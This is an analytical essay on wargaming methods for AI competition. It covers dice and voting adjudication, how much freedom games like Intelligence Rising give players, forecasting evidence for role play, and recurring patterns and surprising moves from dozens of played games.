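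Second attempts change the odds a great deal. A player who needs three successes gets them 65 per cent of the time with four turns and 93 per cent of the time with six. In a race, though, the player may not have time for the extra turns.

These sums also assume that the steps are independent, which is rarely true of real projects. A lab that has let inspectors into the building has shown that it trusts the government, so it is more likely to share its model. Mouat's rules allow for this by giving a bonus to arguments that build on earlier successes.

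### More than success or failure

The dice can also determine how well or badly a move goes. In Mouat's two-dice games, a 12 can mean a notable success and a 2 a disaster, and each has a 1 in 36 chance. His slides list three grades of success (normal, culminating and unfortunate) and three of failure (common failure, defeat and disaster). If the inspection deal ended in disaster, the lab might take offence and close the data centre. If it was an unfortunate success, the inspectors might arrive, but one of them might sell what they see.

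Grades are useful for AI competition because many moves could succeed and still turn out badly. They also let the facilitator use objections about consequences. For example, the rival lab's point that other governments will demand the same terms is a good reason to grade the success as unfortunate.

### Deciding by vote

Some groups won't use dice, so Mouat keeps voting methods in reserve, which he again credits to Sue Collins. The simplest is a show of hands, in which an argument succeeds if a majority supports it. He thinks that having only the options to agree or disagree leads people to decide complex questions on a whim, so he prefers to include a third card that says "I'm not sure", which players should use unless they are certain.

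The number of unsure votes affects how the result is interpreted. Suppose eleven people vote on the inspection deal. If three agree, two disagree and six are unsure, Mouat would read the result as a success that has little effect and nobody much cares about. If six agree and five disagree, the deal also passes, but it is divisive, and a player could argue next turn that it has set off a backlash. Electronic voting allows more options, such as five grades of agreement or a choice between several outcomes, though Mouat says he has never used it in earnest without something failing.

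A vote turns a probability into a certainty. If everyone thinks the deal has a 60 per cent chance and votes for it because success is more likely than failure, it succeeds every time. This makes long plans look much safer than the voters believe they are. A plan with three steps, each of which everyone puts at 70 per cent, always succeeds under voting, but would fail about two times in three if dice decided each step.

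### The argument over chance

The best reason to use dice is that chance represents risk, as the slides put it, and a game without chance hides that risk from the people who are supposed to be managing it. Mouat hands the dice to the player who made the argument and asks whether they are content with the odds. If not, they can spend the turn on a preparatory argument instead. For example, the trailing government's player might first establish that independent engineers will vet every inspector, which weakens the objection about theft but gives her rivals another turn. Choosing between a gamble now and a better chance later is a large part of what leaders in a race have to do.

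Dice also settle disputes. Mouat finds that even professionals can take a long time to agree on what would happen, but agree more quickly on how likely it is. The home government's player may be convinced that the deal would fail but still accept an even chance, which lets the game continue. Rolling dice also lets less likely outcomes happen, such as one with a 30 per cent chance, whereas a group that seeks consensus will nearly always choose the most likely one.

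Some people refuse to roll dice for several reasons listed in the slides, including that they associate dice with children's games, confuse risk with gambling, or don't understand probability distributions. Mouat points out that a spreadsheet's random numbers or a shuffled pack of cards would work as well, and he reports that senior commanders and special forces personnel, who are used to risk, rarely object. If someone senior enough still refuses, he switches to a vote.

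There are stronger objections to dice than embarrassment. Even according to the slides, leaders' decisions may be what matters most in a game, the effects of chance can distract from them, and many games use no chance at all. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) reports a blunter version from Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the US Naval War College. He told the forum that if you focus on the output of adjudication instead of the players' decisions, you've "got your eye on the wrong ball". After a disastrous roll, players tend to talk about their luck. A single failure can also stop a session from reaching the situation its sponsor wanted to explore, and most groups play only once.

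The other serious objection is that rolling dice requires assigning odds, which suggests a precision that nobody has. At the same forum, Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, a US defence research organisation, argued that experts who debate an outcome and compromise can weigh the possibilities much more robustly than dice alone. He thought this style of game suited future technology in particular, because nobody knows what figures to put in a model of it. He also argued that the main source of error in a wargame is that people can't predict their own future decisions, so modelling engagements more accurately does little to make the story more accurate.

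Sepinsky's case is weaker against matrix games than it first appears, because their players debate before they roll. But he is right about precision. The difference between a 70 and a 72 per cent chance of an inspection deal is meaningless, so a formula that gives exact figures implies false precision, and cards in steps of 20 points do so less. The sensible compromise is to keep the dice, use round odds, and record them beside each result, so that nobody later mistakes a lucky roll for a finding.

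### What the number means without a track record

A wargamer can give a marksman an 80 per cent chance of hitting a target because the marksman hit 80 targets out of 100 on the range. This figure is a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. Professional Wargaming lists trials, historical analysis and individual records as sources for such figures. The slides put politics, influence and cyber operations in a separate group, labelled unmeasurable, and most moves in AI competition belong there. For example, no lab has answered enough offers like the one in the inspection game to provide a base rate.

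The 50 per cent chance for the deal in the inspection game is the middle opinion of five people who had read certain briefs and heard certain arguments, so it can't mean that half of such deals succeed. Five other people could reasonably say 20 per cent. Jones, in *Expressing Uncertainty*, quotes the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who writes that probabilities of this kind are "necessarily subjective" and depend on what the person giving them knows. The 83 per cent from two dice has an even weaker basis, because it comes from a count of reasons and a starting point that Mouat chose to keep the story going.

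The number is still useful for showing which moves the group thought were riskier and for making vague claims specific. If a player says that a lab would "definitely" refuse, the slides suggest asking for a percentage, and the answer is often well below 100. Players can also use the number to weigh their choices within the game. But it doesn't justify telling a minister that such a deal has an even chance in reality. Some AI moves have a partial track record, and facilitators should ask for it. A player who argues that a new chip factory will open on schedule should have to say how often earlier ones did.

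Facilitators can also test how well their voters judge uncertainty. Jones describes a quiz from Spiegelhalter in which people answer factual questions and rate their confidence from 5, a pure guess, to 10, complete certainty. A right answer scores 0, 9, 16, 21, 24 or 25 points as confidence rises, and a wrong one loses 0, 11, 24, 39, 56 or 75. People get the best average score by reporting their true confidence. Someone who is 70 per cent sure gains an average of 4 points per question by answering 7, but loses an average of 5 by answering 10.

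Such a quiz would identify the most overconfident players before their votes counted. But it can be scored only because the right answers are known. Nobody will ever learn whether the imaginary lab would have let the inspectors in, so a player can be badly wrong about that for a whole career without being marked down for it.

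## How much freedom AI competition games leave their players

Few of the AI competition games people have run use the full matrix-game procedure, in which players propose actions freely, rivals object and the players argue over the odds. Most keep part of it and fill in the rest with rules, scripts or discussion. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues describe a spectrum of wargames from chess to tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. Towards the role-playing end, players describe their moves in ordinary language and adjudicators propose what happens.

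AI games are hard to place on that line because a designer can leave the moves open but fix who the players are, or let players propose anything but use a table to set what success is worth. One way to compare the games is to ask, for each one, whether a player could offer the inspection deal and who would decide whether the lab accepts it.

### Exercises that end in advice

The loosest format involves almost no adjudication. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of the president's senior security advisers, and recommend how the government should respond to an acute crisis involving frontier AI. Predd and colleagues report on one of these exercises, Two Moonshots, which concerns a rival's progress toward AGI. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion.

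RAND ran another scenario four times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants most wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. The series continued with a biological scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes new government capabilities, such as better early warning of outbreaks, and playbooks for using them.

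Participants in these exercises can recommend anything, including the inspection deal, but nobody has to rule on whether the lab would accept it, because the committee only gives advice. This is a reasonable way to find out what a government lacks, but a weak way to study competition, since all the participants are on the same side and the rival exists only in the briefing. The published record is an after-action report, which gives the recurring concerns and proposals but no sequence of moves and counter-moves.

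A lack of information can limit players as much as restrictions on their actions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments in the exercises depended on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them during the crisis. The paper suggests that public funding and procurement would give governments leverage to get more information. A game that gave every player the same briefing would probably have missed this problem.

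Organisers can also fix an actor's traits and leave its moves open. One AI Futures tabletop exercise assumed a US leadership far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect in reality, and had it lead an international agreement to pause development. Another gave those qualities to China, which also regarded American dominance in AI as unacceptable. Players could still choose their moves, but the premise had already settled whether the leading powers wanted to slow down, which is much of what a race game would normally explore.

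Lux Capital, an investment firm, fixes still more in its AI role-play game. The characters come with names and histories. Lucas or Layla Mayfield, for example, is chief executive of Awesome.ai, whose product went viral among Fortnite players and then on TikTok. The firm also lists the trade-offs in advance, including safety research against better capabilities and open source against proprietary technology. The game takes place as America seeks to secure its military and economic dominance. A player who thinks this is the wrong aim can presumably say so, but has to go against the game's premise to do it.

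### Intelligence Rising as free role play

Intelligence Rising is the most useful case because its designers started with almost no rules and added them over several years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give both 2017 and 2018 as the starting date. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes two years of unstructured play before the first rules, which fits 2017 better. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) dates the project from 2019, which is about when the structured version appeared.

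The designers' case for role play draws partly on forecasting experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong. Both experts and novices were very bad at predicting decisions in a conflict when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. People who acted out the roles with one another did much better. The researchers could check those predictions against what the real parties had decided, but nobody can yet do that for a race to AGI.

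In the unstructured games, players could take any action they had the time and imagination for. They usually chose their own roles with the facilitator's help, ranging from presidents and military leaders to technology companies, advocacy groups and the United Nations. The facilitator sometimes met each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to work out the role and find out which strategic questions interested the player.

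A game lasted four to eight turns, each covering a year or two. Players negotiated, took private and then public actions, and then heard from the facilitator how the world had changed. They launched research projects, poached talent, broke up technology companies and interfered with each other's computer systems. The inspection deal would have fitted easily into this format. The trailing government's player would have negotiated with whoever played the lab, or announced the offer if nobody played the lab.

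Avin and colleagues wanted actions to be realistic but not timid, so they gave players the rule of thumb that one action in ten should be something the player thinks the real actor has only a 10 per cent chance of doing. This is sensible, because if every player always does the most likely thing, the group will never see the kind of surprises that happen regularly in real politics. But the rule relies on players knowing what is likely, and many had little idea what the head of an AI lab does or wants.

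The facilitator decided what each action achieved, sometimes with a random number generator. Results therefore depended on the facilitator's "world model", which the designers tried to keep sound by following research on AI and AI strategy. This is free adjudication. Unlike in a matrix game, players did not have to give reasons for a move, rivals had no set chance to object, and nobody agreed on the odds before the roll.

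In one game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, while a facilitator determined technological progress and the effects of the players' actions. By 2035 in the game, unemployment stood at 17.1 per cent, but most people were content because of a universal basic income and other social services. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Newspaper sources confirmed that someone had developed AGI, and the sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. A reader can't tell how much of this came from the players' decisions and how much from the facilitator.

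The main safeguard was the debrief, in which the facilitator revealed anything still hidden and players recorded what had surprised them and which rulings they disagreed with. The recorded disagreements are useful, but they came too late to change the result.

### How Intelligence Rising gained its rules

The designers then built a semi-structured game for eight players. Two played the Chinese government, as president and defence minister, and two played their American counterparts. The other four were the chief executives and heads of AI research at Tencent and Alphabet. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe further rules that followed in stages, up to a policy tree in 2023. The changes add up to this:

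| Part of the game | Unstructured version | Version with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Players or facilitator choose them | Named governments and companies |
| Research | Any project, with the facilitator deciding results | Technology tree and dice |
| Policy | Any action | Two open actions a turn, with a policy tree from 2023 |
| Negotiation | Free | Free |
| Strength of each side | Facilitator's description | Tracked powers and a budget |
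| Ending | The turns run out | Victory and loss conditions |

A technology tree is a chart of inventions in which players must make progress on earlier ones before pursuing later ones. In the 2020 version, each organisation had a limited supply of AI "talent" to divide between research and products, in public or in secret. Players rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. Cards listed the technology each product needed and how that product affected the rest of the game.

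Players can't improve their odds on those dice by arguing, but they can by moving talent. Suppose a project rolls one die per unit of talent and succeeds if any die shows a 6. One unit gives it a 17 per cent chance, two give 31, three give 42 and four give 52. A lab that spreads four units over four projects has the same 52 per cent chance of at least one success, plus a 13 per cent chance of two or more. Concentrating talent makes sense only if it matters which project succeeds. In a race it often does, because a lab may need one technology before it can reach the rest of the tree.

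The open part of the game affects the fixed part. If two labs have four talent units each and one persuades a unit to switch sides, its chance on a single project rises from 52 to 60 per cent and its rival's falls to 42. The rules set the value of the extra researcher, while the players and the facilitator decide whether the researcher can be persuaded to move. Most of the interesting play in a hybrid game probably happens at such points, so a designer should examine them closely. If talent is easy to poach and dice decide the race, every team will spend its policy actions on recruitment.

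The designers also added a "world chaos" score for global instability. It covers harm from AI, including the possibility that hype distracts governments from problems such as inequality and climate change. In the unstructured game, the facilitator could judge case by case whether a new product had made the world less stable. A single score is easier to follow, but using one means treating very different problems as interchangeable.

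Players kept much more freedom over policy. A player briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, calls the game a sandbox and asks players to act as their assigned company or country might. If the game included a trailing government, its offer of inspection could be one of the two open policy actions in a turn. The policy tree listed some of the policies that players might otherwise have come up with themselves. Even when players can propose something else, a tired team will tend to pick from the list.

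*Beyond human control* (2025) describes the open part of a game played in Paris by twelve people, including former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour into the game, which was set in 2026, the US team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

In a matrix game, a player would have had to make that case, and another could have replied that an invasion might destroy the factories China wanted. Here, the moderator decided both the consequence and its likelihood, based on their own view of international politics. That was quicker, and the moderator may well have been right, but it meant that no player proposed the most dangerous event of the game's first hour.

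Intelligence Rising is therefore similar to a matrix game but not a pure one. Players can propose unlisted actions, and a person decides what those actions achieve. But dice and a chart determine research outcomes without any argument, and policy actions don't require the structured arguments for and against that define a matrix game. The designers seem to recognize the difference, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest a longer exercise in matrix form as a future project.

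### What the designers saw in each version

Avin and colleagues ran both an unstructured and a semi-structured version of their game. They concluded that the unstructured game explored many scenarios, but that this variety made patterns hard to identify. Their list of topics has 21 entries, from chip supply and espionage to religion and social robots, and five or more often came up in a single game. The semi-structured version was more constrained, which gave them a better chance of detecting patterns in what players did.

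This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that rules for moves made the difference. The designers had also fixed the set of roles and chosen in advance which questions the game should explore. Earlier games had put different people in different roles, in groups of very different sizes, so patterns would have been hard to find whatever the rules were. A designer might get much of the benefit by using the same eight roles and starting position each time while leaving every move open. The comparison also relied on only a small number of semi-structured games.

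In almost all the semi-structured games, players kept putting everything they could into research on more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved risky. This could be a real feature of AI races, but the rules may also produce it. Players receive talent that they can use only for research and products, and they see a chart with later boxes they have not yet reached, so most will try to get to the end of it.

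In the game run by Avin and colleagues, players gained more research options as their capabilities grew, until the choice overwhelmed them. Some then chose at random, some took the first option that seemed good enough, and some aimed for a distant technology and ignored the rest. The designers also concede that the mechanics partly caused this, though they suspect that real labs could face the same difficulty if AI speeds up research. A fixed list of moves can evidently be harder to handle than being free to do anything, because players feel obliged to read the list.

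Some players bypassed the research system by proposing new products or founding organisations that were not in the rules. They could do this because a human facilitator was able to accept such moves. A computer game with the same technology tree would have given players no way to make them.

Players in both versions largely had to accept the assumption that technology advances quickly. The designers wanted major changes to arrive within a few elections, partly for drama and partly because they could not stage realistic politics in 2050 or 2100. They pointed out this bias at every debrief. The assumption looks less distorting in 2026 than it did in 2020, but a player who wants to explore a long stall in AI progress still needs a different game.

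Gruetzemacher and colleagues later drew on facilitators' observations from 43 games over four years. They have forms for only 17 of those games, so they rely on facilitators' memories for much of the rest. Adding a technology tree made patterns easier to see during play, but it didn't require anyone to record them.

### Argued odds, written effects

The Long Game Project, which builds tabletop exercises for institutions, keeps a much fuller record. Its sixth published exercise, about the Hugging Face break-in, is the one that Epstein, the project's founder, used to test adjudicators. It concerns what investigators can prove after the break-in rather than a race.

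On paper, this is the closest of these games to a matrix game. Each of the seven roles makes one proposal a turn for six turns, and each turn represents a month. The adjudicator considers stated odds and reasons for and against each proposal before ruling. The log records each ruling and the information behind it, along with the adjudicator's reasoning and confidence. The 21 runs produced 882 rulings, 42 in each run.

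The exercise also varies what the actors will accept as proof of what the AI agents intended. In some games the agents' own reasoning traces are enough, while in others only behaviour counts or a second source has to back up the traces. This would work well in a game about AI competition, where governments might disagree about whether a lab's own logs prove that it has kept a promise. Players would still be free to offer inspections, but whether an offer satisfied the others could depend on the standard of proof.

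The effects of success are much less open. Each proposal has a written effect, which may add to a running total. For example, one total must reach 60 before the lab gives outside investigators access to a part of the incident it had kept in-house. If the inspection deal were in this game, the adjudicator could decide how likely it was to succeed but not what it would lead to. By contrast, a group around a table could decide that inspectors had found something nobody expected.

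Three of the 21 runs were live. In the other 18, a script supplied every proposal, so players had no freedom to make their own. The script also supplied the reasons against each move, which in a matrix game would come from opponents with a stake in the outcome. The software can let a player see the adjudicator's reasoning and make one rebuttal before the roll, which would bring it closer to a matrix game, but none of the replays in Epstein's test could use that feature because a script can't respond to the reasoning. Because of the scripts, the exercise is suitable for comparing adjudicators, as Epstein did by having AI models rule again on the logged moves, but not for finding out what people would do.

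AI models can also be the players. *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026) describes a game in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek compete for computing power, capital and influence in one-year turns, with each company played by its own model. The players can always talk to one another and, in the current version, always report their actions truthfully. Truthful reporting prevents a company from training a model in secret while promising to hold back, a move that matters a great deal in a real race. It also makes cooperation easier than it would be between companies that have to check each other's claims.

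### Games that list every move

Abecassis's *Race to AGI*, in which players run American frontier labs, is at the rule-bound end. Earlier events make a move more effective only if the designer has written a bonus for that situation, and players don't argue for other advantages.

The inspection deal would need its own rule or card. Even then, its requirements and effect would be the same whether or not the lab had promised to accept inspection, because the designer did not foresee that promise when writing the card. The player would at least know the requirements before choosing. In an open game, a player may spend a whole turn preparing an argument that the umpire then finds silly.

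The cast of *Race to AGI* restricts players even more than the list of moves. Governments appear only as dangers to the labs, and no one plays the Chinese or US government. A player who wanted to trade inspections for electricity would have no government to bargain with. The designer could add governments as players and keep written rules, but would then have to decide what each government may offer and how much each offer is worth.

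Games at this end are easier to record. A list of the moves and dice rolls is enough to reconstruct a game, since the rulebook determines everything else. The record of an open game also needs the arguments, the odds and the adjudicator's reasons, which somebody has to write down during the discussion.

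## Whether open games bring out unexpected moves

The extra work of recording an open game is worthwhile only if players do things that a rulebook would have missed. The claim that they do has two parts. First, players who can propose anything can, almost by definition, make a move that the designer never listed. Second, opponents who want different things give one another a reason to look for such a move.

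Suppose the home government's player in the inspection game blocks the deal by threatening the lab's export licences. The trailing government's player still wants access to the model, so she offers to let the home government choose the inspectors. She probably wouldn't have thought of this if nobody had opposed her.

An unexpected move is useful when informed people had not thought of it but take it seriously once they hear it. A move that the designer left out but every expert at the table would have predicted is not useful in this way, nor is one that surprises everyone because it is silly. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) repeats an older list of what games should provide, including new courses of action and previously unknown relationships between parts of a problem.

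### When role play suits a problem

Avin and colleagues justify using role play for AI with five conditions. They take the first three from the policy scholar Edward Parson and the last two from J. Scott Armstrong, who studied forecasting methods at the Wharton School:

- Key outcomes depend on how several parties' decisions interact.
- The parties' options are ambiguous or poorly known.
- Many complex organisations may have to work together.
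- People expect large changes.
- The decision makers are in conflict.

AI competition meets all five conditions. The fourth matters because forecasters can extrapolate from past cases when they expect only small changes. The fifth is the one that bears on surprise, because Avin and colleagues think friction between opponents produces creative ideas and that groups without it rarely reach unusual scenarios.

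But these conditions only identify problems on which other methods struggle, and role play may fail on those problems too. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, also says that role-players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. This is hard to arrange in games about AI, because while a retired diplomat can play a foreign minister, few organizers can recruit someone who has run a frontier lab.

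### What the forecasting experiments tested

The best evidence that acting out a conflict reveals something comes from the forecasting researcher Kesten Green. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay strike and a protest by artists over government support. Some participants read a description and picked the most likely decision from a list. Game theorists received the same material by email. A third group, mostly students, took roles, met their opponents and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time.

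The role-players' decisions matched the real ones 64 per cent of the time. Game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time, and people using unaided judgement were right 28 per cent of the time, about the same as chance.

In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) left out one of the six conflicts because it had no opposing party in the room, and added three others, including a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. Across the resulting eight conflicts, role-players were right 62 per cent of the time, while game theorists and students using their own judgement were both right 31 per cent of the time. The role-play groups' most common answer was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists.

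In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong compared thinking through each party's position in a conflict with acting out the roles. Novices who only thought through the positions forecast the parties' decisions correctly 33 per cent of the time, and naval postgraduate students 31 per cent, when chance was 28. Groups who acted out the roles were right 60 per cent of the time. One analyst predicting what each AI lab would do is therefore a poor substitute for several people playing the labs.

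The studies have weaknesses, most of which Green points out. Eight conflicts are a small sample. There is no sign that the game theorists built formal models, so the results are better evidence about game theorists than about game theory. Green also compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended.

More basically, none of this evidence measures whether role players come up with unexpected moves. Green showed them a list of possible decisions before they began and told them to match their own decision to one of the options. A group that invented an ingenious settlement would have had to choose the closest option. Green says he was not testing how well the methods generate strategic ideas. The experiments therefore support role play only as a way to choose among known options.

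In one anecdote from the papers, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the managers of competing generators in a simulated market. They behaved so differently from how they believed the market would work that they ignored the result. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future", to the firm's detriment. This is a single anecdote, but it shows players surprising themselves, which an open game is supposed to make possible.

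Green also checked his own lists by asking five people to rate how well each option matched what had really happened. For three of the eight conflicts, most of the raters thought no option fully matched. Some of their complaints were about vague wording, so this doesn't prove that the lists lacked ideas. Still, Green had hindsight for most of these lists, an advantage that the designer of a game about AI lacks.

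### Problems that nobody understands yet

The wargaming researcher Stephen Downes-Martin gives a different reason to leave a game open. In an article for War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, he points out that adjudicators have to understand a situation well enough to decide what happens when two plans conflict. Nobody understands a new kind of situation that well, so the outcome reflects what the experts on the panel, or the people who wrote the rulebook or simulation, already believed. If the experts are sure that no lab would admit foreign inspectors, an inspection deal fails in every game, and players soon stop proposing it.

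Downes-Martin's remedy is to let the players help decide the outcomes, since they know as little about the new part of the situation as the adjudicators do. This supports the matrix game's open process. However, a player may be the first person to think of a move, but the group can still only guess whether it would work, so open games should be better at finding moves than at predicting their effects.

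The adjudicators' guesses are still worth keeping. Downes-Martin argued in 2013 that results are unreliable partly because designers treat the players' decisions as the main output of a game. For example, a group's reasoning about why a lab's board would refuse inspectors may be more useful than the offer that prompted it.

Turnitsa adds that some good plans are hard to recognise with any rulebook. A commander often wins by finding and striking what the enemy depends on, which may have little to do with the strength of either army. In Turnitsa's view, judging whether a player has found such a weakness is too complex for a game system and needs human adjudicators. The inspection offer is a plan of this kind because it relies on the lab's need for electricity. A game that tracks only talent and computing power would not reward the player for noticing that need.

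However, Downes-Martin does not think openness is enough. A single game follows only one path through the decisions players could make. It may show how an idea could fail, but it can't show how likely that is or what else could go wrong. He proposes "swarm gaming", in which many small games run at once, each with one player a side and an adjudicator who also keeps the record. Participants rotate through the roles and play again, and the organisers adjust the game between rounds. Players have to keep finding new ways to win because their opponents have seen the old ones.

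He thinks either matrix games or board games would work for this, so on his account some of the unexpected moves that enthusiasts credit to the open format come from repetition. A reader commenting under the article objects that splitting up a group of experts defeats the purpose of gathering them, and suggests running matrix games first and the swarm afterwards. That order seems right for AI, because engineers and diplomats each know things that the other needs.

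Novel moves also deserve some suspicion. Downes-Martin (2019), in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, tells analysts to qualify any move about a new concept according to how much the players know about it. If a move combines two concepts, somebody should understand how they interact. Export-control lawyers may come up with a striking plan to sabotage a training run, but an analyst can learn little from it if none of them knows how labs train models.

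### Twelve patterns from 43 games

The largest body of evidence on AI competition comes from Intelligence Rising, in which players could take two open policy actions each turn, while fixed rules governed research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Three of the four authors facilitated the games and helped design them. The fourth, Alexander Saeri, facilitated none and ran the process for collecting what the others had learned.

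Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, describing its main events and ranking how prominent eleven themes had been. They did so for 17 games. Saeri gave each facilitator their own old forms as a reminder, and each then separately listed answers to three questions, one of which was about recurring storylines and behaviour. The three of them then met, put their answers on virtual sticky notes and sorted these into groups, twelve of which were for recurring behaviour.

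| Recurring pattern | Part of the game that may encourage it |
|---|---|
| Widespread espionage and cyber attacks | A cyber power score and secret actions |
| Several teams reach the most advanced AI together | Published research that every team can use |
| Companies race one another | Victory conditions |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | Victory conditions |
| Teams form national blocs | Two governments, each with its own companies |
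| Taiwan comes up but rarely decides the game | Scores for military power and computing |
| Cooperation is hard and defection common | A secret choice to keep or break a treaty |
| Governments react late and stability falls | New products that create new problems |
| US elections disrupt long-term plans | A dice roll for an election every two turns |
| Government and companies clash over autonomous weapons | Such weapons on the technology tree |
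| Players hoard talent and other resources | Research capacity that depends on them |
| Supply disruptions slow AI but don't stop it | Actions that reduce a rival's research capacity |

This is a modest record of surprises. The article acknowledges that international relations experts would expect many of these trends. The method also favours familiar themes. The form had questions about espionage, military threats, agreements and competition for talent, and all four appear in the results. A strange move that happened only once, in a game for which nobody filled in a form, was unlikely to be recorded on a sticky note.

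The facilitators report that players on government teams often struggled to think of creative or effective regulation, even though they could propose anything. This counts directly against the idea that open games make players more inventive. These players mostly dealt with the last problem that had come up, and some were still working on misinformation and data governance even when companies were close to automating large parts of the workforce.

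### Why the same things keep happening

A pattern that recurs in dozens of games could reflect how AI races work, or it could come from the rules, the facilitators' rulings or the kind of people who play. The cause differs from one pattern to another.

Some patterns were predictable from the game's design. The designers say they built it so that companies would race ahead and create problems for states unless governments took the initiative. Governments fell behind in most games, and the stability score typically dropped from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. It is also unsurprising that elections preoccupied the US team, since the rules called for one every two turns.

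The facilitators' judgement also shaped other patterns. When the US government tried to nationalise an AI company in a game, the facilitators required extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. They report that nationalisation is easier in China than in the West, and that this often gives China an advantage. They may well be right, but the games can't confirm it, because the facilitators built that belief into them. The three facilitators also shared lessons throughout the period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

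The players' culture probably explains part of how China behaved in the games. Players running the Chinese government tended to prioritise AI safety, and in the games China won, teams had often reduced safety risks as far as possible. Most players came from Europe and the United States, and the facilitators doubt that confident portrayals were accurate. The organisers recruited groups by word of mouth, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is common. Such players may see China as the competent central planner they wish existed.

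The most persuasive finding is that no team about to deploy the most advanced AI ever took the chance to delay because of safety concerns, though facilitators explicitly offered it in almost all games. This is contrary to what this culture would suggest. Many of these players knew about the risks, and some had spent the game talking about them, so their opinions can't easily explain the result.

Even if all 43 games had offered the choice and been independent of one another, a true delay rate as high as 7 per cent would still leave about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no delays. A more important limitation is that teams often reached this technology on the final turn, when waiting meant ending the game without winning, whereas real companies have no last turn. An organiser could test the effect of timing by hiding the number of turns from the players, or by continuing for a year of game time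 after deployment.

Other checks would distinguish between the remaining explanations. Each facilitator took part in 15 to 20 games, so the team could compare the three facilitators' games. If Chinese invasions of Taiwan cluster in one facilitator's games, that facilitator's rulings are the likely cause. Groups of Chinese officials, or of people with no interest in AI safety, could play the same scenario. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to develop and run games about AI futures so that they can compare the lessons.

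Wargamers have faced this problem with the use of nuclear weapons. Burns and colleagues summarise a talk by the political scientist Reid Pauly, who studied the records of Cold War games played by senior American officials. The players were consistently reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the organisers asked outright whether they would. Pauly attributes this mostly to deterrence, practical military doubts and concern for reputation. But the records also show that when some players suggested nuclear use, others laughed at them or ignored them. One audience member thought that players feared looking like warmongers in front of their peers.

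That is a warning for open games in particular, because the group suppressed the move even though no rule banned it. A group of AI policy specialists might likewise suppress a proposal to stop regulating altogether or to bomb a data centre. Pauly was enthusiastic about using games to study how groups decide, but he cautioned against treating their outcomes as predictions.

### Moves that surprised somebody

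Published reports contain moves that a designer would be unlikely to put on a card. In one Intelligence Rising example, the players representing Tencent created university scholarships and recruited AI researchers through the company's popular video games. The rules tracked each team's research capacity, but players had to work out how to increase it. Recruiting through video games relied on the players' knowledge that Tencent makes games as well as AI, which would not have mattered if they had played a generic "recruit talent" card.

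Players also made secret deals and broke agreements they had signed. American companies that publicly objected to autonomous weapons sometimes developed them in secret in return for favours from their government. Microsoft signed a treaty against advancing the frontier before the safety research was complete, then secretly carried on. A simple model in which each lab either races or holds back can't represent a company that publicly does one and privately does the other, though a cynic would expect both moves.

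The most consequential suggestion was a participant's request for a better treatment of computing power, which had been so contentious in most games that the designers built a new mechanism for it in response. When they began in 2019, the designers were thinking mainly about research talent, so the players helped them update their list of important resources.

A surprising move can also be a sign of failure. In one of the few Cold War games in which players chose nuclear weapons, the team playing the Soviet Union said it did so "because they could not think of anything else". The team had written the strike as a contingency plan and never got the chance to give the order. The players said that with more time for discussion they might not have used the weapons, but an analyst who saw only the outcome might have taken the choice for an insight into Soviet thinking.

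Intelligence Rising's facilitators also had the impression that players were more creative in person than online, often because teammates argued with one another across a table. This suggests that some of the creativity people credit to the game's format comes from the conversation between players.

### What fixed rules can bring out

Rule-bound games can also surprise their designers, because nobody can foresee every combination of rules. A game with 40 action cards has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible sets of three, and its designer will not have thought through most of them. Players are still finding new ideas in chess, even though its rulebook is short.

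Late in games of Intelligence Rising, one alliance surprisingly often led in cyber power while the other led in AI research. The alliance with more cyber power could then steal the other's research on the final turn and reverse the outcome of the race. This followed from two tracked scores and a rule about secret actions. The facilitators also noticed that building up military power was less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because armies grow in public, while players can often build cyber power in secret.

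Scarcity can have a similar effect. Avin and colleagues limited the supply of AI talent partly because they expected competition for it to push players towards more creative solutions. The Tencent recruitment drive is an example, since nobody would have needed to look for talent among video-game players if the supply had been unlimited.

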